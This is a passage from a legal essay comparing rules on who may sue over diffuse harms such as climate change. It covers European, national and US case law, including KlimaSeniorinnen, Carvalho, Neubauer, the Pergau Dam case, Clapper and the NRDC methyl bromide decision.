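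The Strasbourg judges concluded that it would be wrong to apply their earlier pollution case law directly to climate change and that they needed an approach designed for it. They noted that the earlier cases involved an identifiable source, such as a steelworks, and people who lived near it, whereas greenhouse gases come from countless sources, most of them ordinary activities like heating and transport. Carbon dioxide is not toxic at normal concentrations, and it does its damage through a long chain of effects that nobody can predict exactly for a given place. No measure at a single site would solve the problem.

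The Court then had to decide who could be a victim. It sometimes accepts complaints from "potential victims", members of a class whom a law may affect, but with climate change that class would include virtually everyone. Admitting too many people would make the Court a place to contest general policy, while admitting too few might keep even an obvious government failure from ever reaching a judge. The Court settled on two conditions for individuals, which together set a threshold it called "especially high". The applicant must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change, and there must be a pressing need to protect that person individually because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

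The Court held that none of the four women had standing. It accepted that older women are more likely to fall ill or die in heatwaves, but said that belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. Three of the women had supplied medical records and described how heatwaves affected their health, but the Court found that none of them had a critical condition that air conditioning, a change of routine or some other available precaution could not relieve. The fourth had a certificate for asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

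The test for associations is much easier to meet. An association must

- be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there
- pursue, under its statutes, a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which may include protecting them from climate change
- be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people in that country who face specific threats from climate change.

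The Court also considers factors such as the association's non-profit character, its membership and the openness of its governance. The association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as a victim, as it would under the American rule. The Swiss association met the test, so the Court could examine whether Switzerland had broken the law.

It held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on their life, health and quality of life. Governments have little discretion over whether to aim for carbon neutrality, and a great deal over how to get there. In judging a country's record, the Court asks whether it has

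- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantified the emissions it may still produce until then
- set intermediate targets
- shown whether it is meeting them
- kept them up to date
- acted in good time and consistently.

One failing will not usually be enough for a violation, but Switzerland had several. Its law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although its government had acknowledged scientific findings that industrialised countries needed cuts of 25 to 40%, and average emissions between 2013 and 2020 were only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a new law in a 2021 referendum, and the stopgap that followed covered only the years to 2024. The authorities had not set a carbon budget. The Court found a violation by 16 votes to 1. It left Switzerland to choose its measures, without ordering a particular percentage cut, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers,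 the body of government representatives that oversees compliance with the Court's judgments.

The referendum left the Court open to the objection that it had overruled the people. The Court answered that democracy includes the rule of law and that judges complement elected bodies without replacing them. It also said that those who will suffer most from climate change, including people not yet born, have no part in today's decisions, so politicians are tempted to put short-term interests first. This is a good reply to Scalia's faith in elections when most of the harm falls on later generations, but it is weaker when today's voters bear the harm.

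The Court repeatedly tied its rule for associations to climate change. It cited the urgency of the problem, the risk of irreversible damage, the burden on future generations, and treaties in which governments had accepted that they must act. An association worried about another widespread risk, such as the risk from releasing an AI model, would have to persuade the Court to extend the rule.

Critics have attacked the Court for setting a high threshold for individuals while applying mostly formal criteria to the association (Sefkow-Werner, 2025, *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*). The sole dissenter, Judge Tim Eicke, thought that the majority had exceeded the Court's jurisdiction under Article 34. The new test also leaves room for judgment, since "genuinely qualified and representative" could mean a large membership or merely a good record.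 In June 2026 it was still uncertain how the Court would apply the criteria in later climate cases (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

### Norway and Bonaire

In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, decided in October 2025, two environmental associations and six young people challenged Norway's 2016 decision to grant ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. As in the Swiss case, the court granted standing to the associations but not to the individuals.

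The associations lost on the merits, but the Court set out a procedural duty that may help other claimants. Before a state authorises a petroleum project, it must assess the project's effects in good faith and on the best available science. The assessment must include emissions from burning the oil and gas, even if they are burned abroad, and the state must consult the public while it can still refuse the project. Norway had put off studying those emissions until companies applied to start production. The Court unanimously accepted the delay because Norwegian law required a full assessment before any production could begin. Judges can review such a case by comparing the assessment with what the law requires it to contain, so a claimant need not prove how much warming a licence will cause.

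The District Court in The Hague was the first Dutch court to apply the *KlimaSeniorinnen* framework, in a case about Bonaire, a low-lying Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that belongs to the Netherlands and faces rising seas. Greenpeace sued with eight residents. In September 2024 the court admitted Greenpeace under Article 3:305a but rejected the residents' claims, because Greenpeace's claim already covered their interests and they had not shown that they were personally and directly affected, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. the Netherlands*.

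The judgment on the merits followed on 28 January 2026. According to the Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the Dutch Climate Act contained no binding target for 2030. The government had a non-binding target of cutting emissions by 55%, but the chance of reaching it with existing and proposed measures was below 5%. The government had known for three decades that Bonaire was especially vulnerable, but took concrete steps towards a full plan for the island only after a recommendation in 2023. The court also found unlawful discrimination, because people in the European Netherlands had received more systematic protection sooner.

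The Hague District Court gave the Dutch state 18 months to put binding emissions targets for the whole economy into law and to disclose how much the country may still emit. It also ordered a climate adaptation plan for Bonaire that the state can carry out by 2030. In November 2026 the appeal court largely refused to suspend these orders, but it allowed the government to leave international aviation and shipping out of the targets for now (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). The state's appeal is still pending, and a ruling is not expected before the end of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*.

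The Dutch law article *Staat discrimineert burgers Bonaire bij bescherming tegen klimaatverandering* records that some people accused Greenpeace of using Bonaire's citizens to spread an ideological message aimed mainly at climate policy in Europe. Any rule that lets an organisation sue without a mandate is open to this complaint, and the lighter conditions for idealistic groups make it easier to raise. The complaint has limited force here because eight residents had joined the claim and the adaptation plan is for the island itself. It fits the emission targets better, because they will change a great deal in the European Netherlands and very little on Bonaire.

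### The Court of Justice of the European Union

An association challenging an EU law rather than a national one must go to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which is separate from the court in Strasbourg. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a person challenge an act addressed to someone else only if the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them. An exception for certain regulatory acts does not cover legislation.

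The meaning of "individual concern" dates from a 1963 case in which Plaumann, a clementine importer, challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the import duty on the fruit. The Court held that a decision concerns a person individually only if it affects them because of attributes "peculiar to them", or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, and so puts them in much the same position as the decision's addressee. Plaumann failed because anyone can start importing clementines.

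Claims about diffuse harm almost always fail the *Plaumann* test. In *Carvalho*, ten families from the EU, Kenya and Fiji and an association of young Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, challenged the EU's target of cutting emissions by 40% from 1990 levels. They described droughts, floods, heatwaves and disappearing winters that threatened their farms and other livelihoods. The EU courts held that climate change is likely to affect everybody in one way or another, so it did not single out any of the claimants. The Court of Justice confirmed the dismissal in March 2021. It rejected the argument that a breach of fundamental rights is always individual, because accepting it would let almost anyone bring a case. In *Sabo*, decided the same year, people living in or near heavily logged forests lost for the same reason when they challenged EU rules that treat burning wood as renewable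 energy.

The claimants in *Carvalho* pointed out the paradox that the more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it. Francis Jacobs, an Advocate General (an official who gives the judges an independent opinion), had made the same criticism in 2002, arguing that widespread harm was a reason to admit a challenge. He proposed a test of substantial adverse effect. The Court declined to follow him, saying that only the member states could change the system, by amending the treaty.

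The Court defends its position by pointing to other routes. Someone affected by a national measure that applies EU law can sue in a national court, which can then ask the Court whether the EU law is valid. Member states and EU institutions can also bring challenges without showing any concern of their own. But a claimant in a national court needs a national measure to challenge, and a family that thinks a target is too low will often have none. The judges could have kept *Plaumann* and softened the paradox by borrowing the Dutch idea and granting standing to a suitable association, since this would not mean granting it to 450 million people.

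### The Aarhus Convention and internal review

Environmental treaties partly relax restrictive standing rules. The Aarhus Convention, signed in 1998, guarantees the public access to environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and access to the courts. An organisation that promotes environmental protection and meets any requirements of national law counts as part of the "public concerned", so it can challenge the permits the Convention covers, such as those for large industrial plants, without showing an injury of its own. Article 9(3) adds a looser duty to let members of the public challenge other breaches of national environmental law, subject to criteria that each country may set.

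Countries set very different criteria. A 2019 study cited by the European Court of Human Rights found broad standing in only 13 of the then 28 EU member states. Others have required, for example, a minimum number of members, several years of activity or a connection with the area. The Court of Justice has limited how far states can restrict standing. In a 2022 case brought by the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe, it held that Germany must let an approved environmental association challenge the authorities' approval of software in Volkswagen diesel cars that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather. German law had given the association no standing to do so. The software harmed nobody in particular, since it added a little pollution to everyone's air, and without the association probably no one would have contested the approval.

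A 2006 regulation created a procedure called internal review for decisions by the EU's own institutions. An environmental association can ask the institution that adopted an act to reconsider it on the ground that it breaks environmental law. If the institution refuses, its refusal is a decision addressed to the association, which can then go to court without meeting the *Plaumann* test.

The original procedure covered only acts of individual scope, such as a permit for a single product. In 2017 the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found the EU in breach of the treaty, and in 2021 legislators extended the procedure to general rules. An association must be an independent non-profit body with environmental protection as its main aim and must have existed for more than two years. Since 2023 a group of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states can also apply, with at least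 250 from each. The procedure covers only environmental law. It also still excludes legislation, so it would not have helped the claimants in *Carvalho*.

### *Neubauer*: individuals win in Germany

In March 2021, in the same week as the final ruling in *Carvalho*, the German Federal Constitutional Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who can sue. The climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other, mostly young, claimants had challenged the 2019 Climate Protection Act, which required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 but said too little about what would happen afterwards.

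The court held that a person's own fundamental rights can be affected even if very many other people are affected too, and that someone bringing a constitutional complaint need not be affected differently from the general public. It rejected the complaints of two environmental associations that wanted to act as advocates for nature, because German constitutional law gave them no such role. By contrast, the later Strasbourg ruling admitted an association's complaint but not those of the individuals.

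Individuals could succeed on the merits because the court considered their future freedom. It did not find that Germany had broken its duty to protect them from climate change. Germany can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it is to meet its climate goals, and the Act allowed it to use up most of that amount by 2030. Almost everything people do still involves emissions, directly or indirectly, so the government would later have to restrict their lives drastically and with little time to adjust. The Act therefore already threatened the freedom of people who would be alive in the 2030s. The court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would be cut after 2030.

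### Can anyone be the victim of a climate wrong?

Mayer (2026) argues in *Victims in Climate Litigation* that no individual is legally a victim of a government's failure to limit its emissions, so courts have been looking for victims who do not exist. Climate change harms people, and the government's failure harms society, but the law calls someone a victim only when the harm follows fairly directly from the wrong. In a climate case, a claimant would have to establish three links between the two.

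First, a physical event such as a flood has to cause the person's loss, although the loss also depends on where they live and how well the authorities prepared. Then climate change has to have caused the event. Studies can show that warming made a type of storm more likely, but not that a particular storm would never have happened without it. Finally, the defendant's wrong has to have caused the climate change. Mayer supposes that unlawful inaction raised the United Kingdom's carbon dioxide emissions by 10% in 2023, which would warm the planet by about one hundred-thousandth of a degree. The inaction might also have benefited the claimant, for instance through lower energy bills.

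Mayer compares this to cutting funds for basic medical research. More people will probably die as a result, but nobody could ever say which ones. On this view, the difficulty would remain even if every fact were known, so it is more serious than a lack of evidence.

Some courts have replied that without victims there could be no climate cases. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court has said so openly, and the Strasbourg judges had a similar worry. Mayer rightly calls this circular, because the need for a lawsuit does not prove that someone has suffered a legal injury. A better reply is that how much someone contributes to a harm and how directly they cause it are separate questions. If a thousand factories each add a harmless amount of poison to a lake and together make it lethal, the law would fail the people who drink from it by treating none of the factories as having wronged them. Mayer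 acknowledges that a tiny contribution to a huge problem can be significant, but doubts that there is a legal basis for holding one emitter liable for what all the others did. That is a strong objection to a claim for damages, but it matters less when the claimant asks only that a state do its own share, as Urgenda and the Swiss association did.

*Neubauer* also avoids most of the causal chain. The harm was the restrictions that the German state itself would have to impose, so the claimant did not have to link the law to a storm or to another country's emissions. Mayer's argument does not apply to failures to adapt either, so it does not affect the part of the Bonaire judgment about protecting the island.

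The argument against *KlimaSeniorinnen* is harder to answer. The Strasbourg court has never accepted an individual as the victim of a climate wrong, and it dismissed four later cases because the individual applicants could not show that they were victims. If no individual is a victim, it is unclear whom the association represents, and Mayer thinks the Court in effect allowed public-interest litigation that Article 34 rules out. Mayer would welcome such litigation if the treaty permitted it. National courts don't have this problem, as the Dutch Supreme Court pointed out in *Urgenda*, because a national legislature can give associations standing without requiring anyone in particular to be a victim.

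## Open standing rules in Britain, Canada, India, Africa, Brazil and the Philippines

Mayer's objection to the Swiss ruling does not apply in countries where a claimant need not be a victim. Britain, Canada, India, Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and the Philippines all let some claimants sue on the public's behalf without having suffered harm themselves. Judges and legislators there have had to decide who qualifies.

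### Britain's "sufficient interest"

In England and Wales, section 31(3) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows a judicial review to proceed in the High Court only if the claimant has "a sufficient interest in the matter to which the application relates". The Act does not define the phrase. In an early case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a federation of small businesses lacked standing to challenge a tax amnesty for casual newspaper workers, but indicated that the federation could have challenged an exceptionally grave or widespread illegality. English judges therefore decide standing partly on the strength of the case, which American federal judges are not supposed to do.

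Campaign groups soon benefited, including Greenpeace, which obtained standing to challenge permission for radioactive discharges at the Sellafield nuclear site. PILA's *R (on the application of Greenpeace Ltd) -v- Inspectorate of Pollution* records that Greenpeace had 2,500 supporters in the area and enough expertise to bring a focused challenge, though the judge warned that not every interest group would qualify.

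The High Court went further in the Pergau Dam case, *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1994), because the World Development Movement, which campaigned for better overseas aid, did not need local supporters to have standing. According to the judgment, Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, offered Malaysia up to £68.25 million towards a hydroelectric dam in March 1989, subject to an economic appraisal. Two weeks later the British builders raised their price from £316 million to £397 million. Officials calculated that Malaysians would pay £100 million more for electricity over the dam's 35-year life than with cheaper alternatives, and the senior aid official advised against the project. The Foreign Secretary approved the aid anyway in 1991, by which time the likely sum had grown to £108 million.

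The governing statute allowed aid "for the purpose of promoting the development" of a country, and the judges held that paying for an uneconomic dam did not qualify. The aid cost less than two pounds per person in Britain, so no taxpayer had a financial reason to sue. The judges gave the Movement standing because of the importance of the rule of law and of the issue, the nature of the breach, the Movement's prominent role in the field, and the likely absence of any other responsible challenger. The last reason matters most for diffuse harm because it counts the lack of an obvious claimant in favour of standing, which the US Supreme Court has long refused to do.

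Scottish law now takes a similar approach. In the UK Supreme Court's *Walton v The Scottish Ministers* (2012), the chairman of a local group challenged a bypass around Aberdeen. He lost on the merits, but the Court held that he had standing and that a claimant need not always show a personal interest when an act affects the public generally. Otherwise an unlawful act could go unchallenged because it affected everyone equally. Judges need only keep out the "busybody", who interferes in matters that are not his legitimate concern.

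Lord Hope gave the example of wind turbines that would block an osprey's route to its fishing loch. The turbines would harm nobody's property, and an osprey can't sue, so somebody has to be able to bring a case on its behalf. In *Lujan*, by contrast, Kelly and Skilbred needed firm travel plans before they could sue over threats to crocodiles and elephants. But a claimant's personal stake can matter in Britain at the remedy stage. The UK Supreme Court said that even if Walton had been right about the law, it would not have cancelled the road, because doing so would have damaged other public and private interests.

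### The Good Law Project

Britain's open standing rules can still exclude a campaign group. The Good Law Project, a non-profit that campaigns through litigation on many subjects, and the Runnymede Trust, a race-equality charity, challenged the appointment of Dido Harding and Mike Coupe to senior pandemic jobs without open competition. In February 2022 the High Court found that the government had made two appointments without complying with its legal duty to consider equality, but only the Trust won that ruling, because the Project lacked standing. The Project's articles of association listed aims such as sound administration and access to justice. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *A question of standing* (2022), the judges said that an organisation cannot give itself standing by writing its aims so broadly that they cover almost any public law error.

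*R (on the application of Good Law Project Ltd and another)* (Castle, 2022), a barrister's note on the ruling, advises that a representative claimant will probably need to act for its members or for a directly affected section of the public. This advice may overstate the ruling where harm is diffuse, because the judges remarked that the case before them did not affect all members of the public equally.

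Eight months later another judge held that the Project could not challenge three government contracts for Covid antibody tests. Monckton Chambers' *Good Law Project’s antibody testing challenge dismissed* (2022) reports the judge's view that the Project was a stranger with no commercial interest. This is hard to reconcile with Pergau, since both cases were about ministers' use of public money. The World Development Movement had specialised in aid, whereas the Project had no comparable record in medical procurement. But a rule that favours specialists leaves nobody to challenge decisions on subjects in which nobody specialises.

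In February 2026 the Project lost on standing again, in a challenge to the equality regulator's guidance on trans people's access to toilets and other single-sex facilities. The judge accepted that it had a "sincere interest", as the Law Gazette reported, but three directly affected people were already in the case, and they lost on the merits. In *Grounds of Appeal and Skeleton Argument GLP v EHRC*, the Project's lawyers, Stilitz, Slarks and colleagues (2026), argue that it has worked on trans rights since 2020 and that more than 14,600 donors gave over £600,000 to its recent campaign. The US Supreme Court would probably call this an attempt to spend its way into standing. The argument is stronger in England, because years of work on a subject are evidence of the expertise that judges look for. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed to hear the three individuals' application for permission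 to appeal, according to Good Law Project's *EHRC guidance* (2026).

The Court of Appeal had meanwhile restated the general position in a case about landlord licensing in Luton. LexisNexis' *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2026) lists those who may have a sufficient interest, including associations suing for their members, pressure groups with expertise in a field, and bodies set up to campaign on a particular national or local issue. A specialist group remains well placed to establish standing, unlike a general-purpose litigator.

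### Canada's three factors

Canadian judges weigh three factors when deciding whether to grant public-interest standing: whether the case raises a serious issue that a court can decide, whether the claimant has a real stake or a genuine interest in it, and whether the lawsuit is a reasonable and effective way to bring the issue to court. The Supreme Court of Canada relaxed the third factor in *Downtown Eastside Sex Workers* (2012). Judges had sometimes refused standing because somebody else could have sued. The Court let a former sex worker and a Vancouver society run by sex workers challenge the criminal laws on prostitution, even though a defendant in a criminal trial could have raised the same arguments.

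In *Council of Canadians with Disabilities* (2022), the Council and two patients challenged British Columbia's rules on psychiatric treatment without consent. The patients later withdrew, and the government argued that a court could not judge such rules without a patient's own story. The Court unanimously let the Council continue because it could bring evidence from patients and other witnesses at trial.

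Suppose the Canadian health ministry allows more pesticide residue in bread, adding a tiny cancer risk for 40 million people, and skips a scientific review that the statute requires. A consumer group that has worked on food safety for ten years sues. The group would probably get standing. Whether the ministry could lawfully skip the review is a serious question, and a judge can answer it from the ministry's file. The group's record shows a genuine interest, which would be hard to show for a new group formed to embarrass the minister. The lawsuit is also an effective way to raise the issue, because no individual consumer is likely to pay for one. If farm workers who had fallen ill were already suing over the same decision, a judge might conclude that the group's case added nothing and let it make arguments in theirs instead.

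### India

The Indian Supreme Court widened standing in *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), a case lawyers brought over the government's power to transfer and appoint judges. Justice P.N. Bhagwati wrote that any member of the public acting in good faith could sue over a public wrong, or on behalf of people whose poverty or disadvantage kept them out of court. A letter to the judges could be enough to start a case.

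In 1985 the lawyer M.C. Mehta petitioned India's Supreme Court about Delhi's polluted air, and in 1998 it ordered the city's whole bus fleet to switch to compressed natural gas. Roger Diamond had failed with a similar complaint in Los Angeles, where the court thought it lacked the practical power to grant relief. The Indian court did achieve the switch, but bus operators missed the original 2001 deadline and the court had to keep supervising the process.

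### Kenya and South Africa

Kenya and South Africa put open standing in their constitutions. Article 22 of Kenya's 2010 Constitution lets a person sue over a violated or threatened right in the public interest, for a group, or for someone who cannot act in their own name. It also bars courts from charging a fee to start such a case. Article 258 allows the same kinds of suit over any breach of the Constitution, and claimants have used these provisions to challenge the state's digital identity scheme. Under Article 70, claimants enforcing environmental rights need not show that anyone has suffered loss or injury.

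Section 38 of South Africa's 1996 Constitution has a similar list of claimants but covers only the Bill of Rights. But that Bill includes a right to lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair administrative action, so claimants can challenge many unlawful executive decisions as breaches of that right. Judges still check that the claimant is really acting in the public interest by considering whether there is another effective way to bring the challenge, how many people the decision affects, and whether those people have had a chance to be heard.

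### Brazil's public civil action

Brazil's 1985 public civil action law lists the bodies that may sue over diffuse and collective interests. They include public prosecutors, public defenders, the federal, state and municipal governments, and associations that have existed for at least a year and whose bylaws cover the interest. A judge can waive the one-year rule. An individual can't bring this action, but any citizen can use an older procedure, the popular action, to challenge a government act that harms public property or the environment.

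Brazil's system is unusual because of its independent prosecutors. They have salaries and staff, so they don't have to collect four cents from each victim. They can also open a civil inquiry and demand documents before suing, which helps with Smuha's "knowledge gap". A weakness is that the public depends on the prosecutors' priorities, though an association can sue if prosecutors do nothing.

### *Oposa* and generations unborn

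In 1990 several dozen Philippine children, represented by their parents, asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. They said that only about 850,000 hectares of virgin old-growth rainforest were left and that logging would destroy those too. The trial judge dismissed the case. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) the Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for the generations to come. The Court based their right to sue for future generations on each generation's responsibility to preserve nature for the next.

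The ruling hardly depended on including future generations, because the living children could have made the same demand under the Philippine Constitution's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". The Court decided only that the case could go ahead, not whether the licences were unlawful, and no court went on to cancel them in that case. One judge, Florentino Feliciano, agreed with the result but worried that the right was too broad for a trial court to work out what the government had to do.

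*Oposa* had more influence on later rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court adopted a procedure that lets any Filipino citizen sue to enforce environmental law on behalf of others, including "generations yet unborn".

Judges elsewhere have often not addressed such arguments. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen 2025) collects 83 climate cases from 24 countries and three international bodies in which the claimants or the judges referred to future generations. In 18 cases the judges ignored the claimants' argument about future generations, and in another 14 they mentioned it only when summarising the claim. Seven cases, including *Carvalho*, failed for lack of standing. Courts in Brazil, Colombia, India, Nepal and South Africa were more receptive than most courts in richer countries. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the collection is incomplete and more than a third of the cases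 are American.

These figures suggest that getting into court is often not the main difficulty. Australian judges have raised the interests of later generations on their own initiative because planning and environmental statutes there require officials to consider them. In one case, officials had refused a coal mine partly because its economic benefits would go to people alive now while later generations bore the environmental costs. Under such a statute, a judge can check whether officials considered those interests, whoever brings the case.

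Koistinen also discusses a philosophical obstacle called the non-identity problem. A large change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Most people alive in 2150 might therefore never have existed under a cleaner policy, which makes it hard to say that the dirtier one wronged them. In *Neubauer* the German court avoided the problem by holding that unborn people do not yet have individual rights, but that the state still has a duty to protect their interests.

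### Objections and filters

The usual objection to open standing is that it would flood the courts. The British government proposed a stricter test in 2013 but dropped the idea the next year, according to LexisNexis' *Recalibrating public interest standing in judicial review* (2022). The government itself estimated that campaign groups, charities and similar bodies were bringing only about 50 judicial reviews a year, which is as low as the 10-dollar example would lead us to expect.

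English judges can also reject weak claims at the permission stage, before a full hearing and without a long argument about who brought them, because the claimant must show an arguable case. In December 2025 a parish council challenged the approval of a large solar farm in Kent. The High Court heard and decided the case in two days the following April, according to Mondaq's *Project nutcracker solar court victory*. The four months between the challenge and the decision are still a real delay for a builder.

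The objection about self-appointed representatives is stronger. A lawyer who sues for a whole city may not know what its people want, or may harm some of them. In *Almitra Patel* (2000), a petition about rubbish in Delhi led the Indian Supreme Court to compare giving slum dwellers new land with rewarding a pickpocket. Those slum dwellers were among the people the petitioner had sued for. A representative may also argue the case badly and lose it for everyone. Brazil's law therefore allows a new action on new evidence if the first failed for lack of proof. South Africa's check on whether affected people have had a chance to be heard addresses the problem in *Almitra Patel* more directly.

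Critics also say that campaigners use the courts to continue political fights they have lost elsewhere. The Good Law Project's crowdfunding makes it easy to criticise on this ground. But a political motive does not make an unlawful decision lawful, and companies that challenge regulations often have political aims too. The criticism is stronger when the claim has little legal basis and the claimant mainly wants publicity, and courts can discourage such claims with costs orders.

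Indian judges impose penalties for frivolous claims. In *State of Uttaranchal v. Balwant Singh Chaufal* (2010), the Supreme Court ordered petitioners to pay 100,000 rupees for a pointless challenge to the age of a state's chief lawyer, and told judges to check petitioners' credentials. In 2021 the Delhi High Court ordered the actor Juhi Chawla and two others to pay 2 million rupees for bringing an ordinary civil suit to stop the rollout of 5G mobile networks. The court said they wanted publicity. Appeal judges later cut the sum to 200,000 rupees. A penalty of 2 million rupees could also deter a careful claimant whose evidence about a new technology is still incomplete. Brazil reserves its harshest sanction for associations that sue in bad faith. They and the directors responsible may have to pay ten times the court costs.

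English costs rules can deter good claims as well as bad ones, because the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. In environmental cases, a cap usually limits this to £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. When the Badger Trust challenged badger culling in a 2025 case, Natural England, a government agency, tried to raise the cap. The judge refused, partly because examining a charity's accounts in detail would discourage others from suing, according to the slides in *Planning High Court 2025 Session 2*. A challenge to government software would not get this protection automatically, even if the software affected as many people as a polluted river.

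South Africa's rule on legal costs gives claimants more protection. The High Court granted Biowatch, an environmental group, access to most of the official information it had requested about permits for genetically modified crops, but ordered it to pay the legal costs of Monsanto, a seed company that had joined the case. In *Biowatch Trust v. Registrar, Genetic Resources* (2009), the Constitutional Court cancelled that order and held that someone who sues the state over constitutional rights and loses should not normally have to pay the state's costs, unless the claim was frivolous or otherwise improper.

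## When a risk of future harm is enough to sue

American federal judges must ask how likely a claimant is to be harmed, because *Lujan* requires an injury that is actual or imminent. Judges who let claimants sue on the public's behalf seldom have to ask this. The requirement is a problem when a pollutant, a badly designed car part or an unsafe AI model gives each person only a small chance of serious injury. The Supreme Court has never said how big the chance must be.

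### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

In 2008 Congress made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad by no longer requiring that they be suspected foreign agents. American lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued on the day the law passed. Their work involved talking to people such as the relatives of Guantánamo detainees, and they thought the government was likely to intercept these conversations.

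In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five of the nine justices held that the claimants lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would have to happen before they were harmed. The government would have to target the claimants' contacts, use the 2008 law instead of its other powers, get approval from a special intelligence court, succeed in intercepting the contacts, and catch a conversation that included a claimant. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, regardless of the others, all five would happen only about 33% of the time.

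In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, Breyer (2013) wrote for the four dissenters that the steps leading to interception were much more likely than the majority had found. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client. In 2011 it made 1,676 applications to the intelligence court, withdrew two and won approval for the rest. Breyer added that certainty had never been the test, and listed looser phrases the Court had used in earlier cases, such as "realistic danger" and "reasonable probability".

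The majority partly conceded this in a footnote, acknowledging that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court presented the two phrases as alternatives, so a claimant needs to satisfy only one. Neither phrase specifies a numerical probability.

In *Clapper*, the Court also rejected two ways around the test. The claimants could not rely on the cost of precautions such as travelling to speak to people in person, just as the associations in *Alliance* later could not rely on the cost of their studies. The Court also rejected the suggestion that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the claimants' communications, because claimants have to prove their own standing and the judge's ruling might reveal to a terrorist whether he was being watched. Someone who suspects that officials have seen alarming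 test results for an unreleased AI model would have similar trouble getting the evidence.

Some environmental lawyers feared that *Clapper* would end lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Legal Planet's *Did the Supreme Court Just Shut the Courthouse Door on Environmental Plaintiffs* (2013) gives the example of a person whose risk of cancer rises from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000. The risk is 100 times higher, but the person will almost certainly not get cancer.

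The Court considered the risk of future harm again in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose false alerts it sent to businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the agency's files. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the example of a person who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and has nothing to be compensated for if they arrive safely.

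Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a claimant can seek a court order to prevent future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The decision's stricter rule for damages matters less here, because claimants in judicial review nearly always seek an order. But they must sue after the danger starts to look serious and before the harm occurs, and for a new technology that period may be short.

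### Counting the likely victims

Lower courts have had to decide how much risk is substantial. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations, came closest to setting a figure in a case about a pesticide.

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests, and the gas damages the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A treaty banned the gas in rich countries from 2005 but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The EPA permitted 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption for that year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thought this was too much, and its expert predicted that it would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

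In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit granted standing after first dismissing the case because the risk to each NRDC member in any one year seemed trivial. The judges changed their minds after the EPA's own expert, who had built the model that both sides used, told them that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. An industry expert put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, so the rule would give about 2.5 of them cancer on the first estimate and 3.9 on the second. The judges inferred that two to four members would fall ill.

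A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000 is about 1 in 14 million per year over a 70-year life. The choice between these two ways of stating the same risk decided whether NRDC could sue. The judges declined to say whether a numerical approach was right. NRDC then lost on the merits because it relied on later agreements between the treaty countries, which the judges held were not enforceable law.

The next year the same court made the test harder to meet in a case about tyres. After a series of fatal blowouts, Congress ordered a regulation requiring new cars to warn drivers about a significantly under-inflated tyre. The road safety agency's rule allowed the warning light to take up to 20 minutes to come on, and did not require the system to work with every replacement tyre. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, sued for a stricter rule. The agency did not dispute the group's standing,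 but the carmakers joined the case and disputed it. AI developers would probably do the same if a safety group challenged the clearance of their models.

Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a claimant must show both

- a substantially increased risk of harm because of the government's decision
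- a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

A person whose risk rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million easily passes the first part, because the risk is 1,000 times higher, but probably fails the second. A person whose risk rises from 30% to 30.001% passes the second part but probably fails the first. Kavanaugh added that courts should read "substantial" very strictly, and that 130,000 remote claims are no stronger than one.

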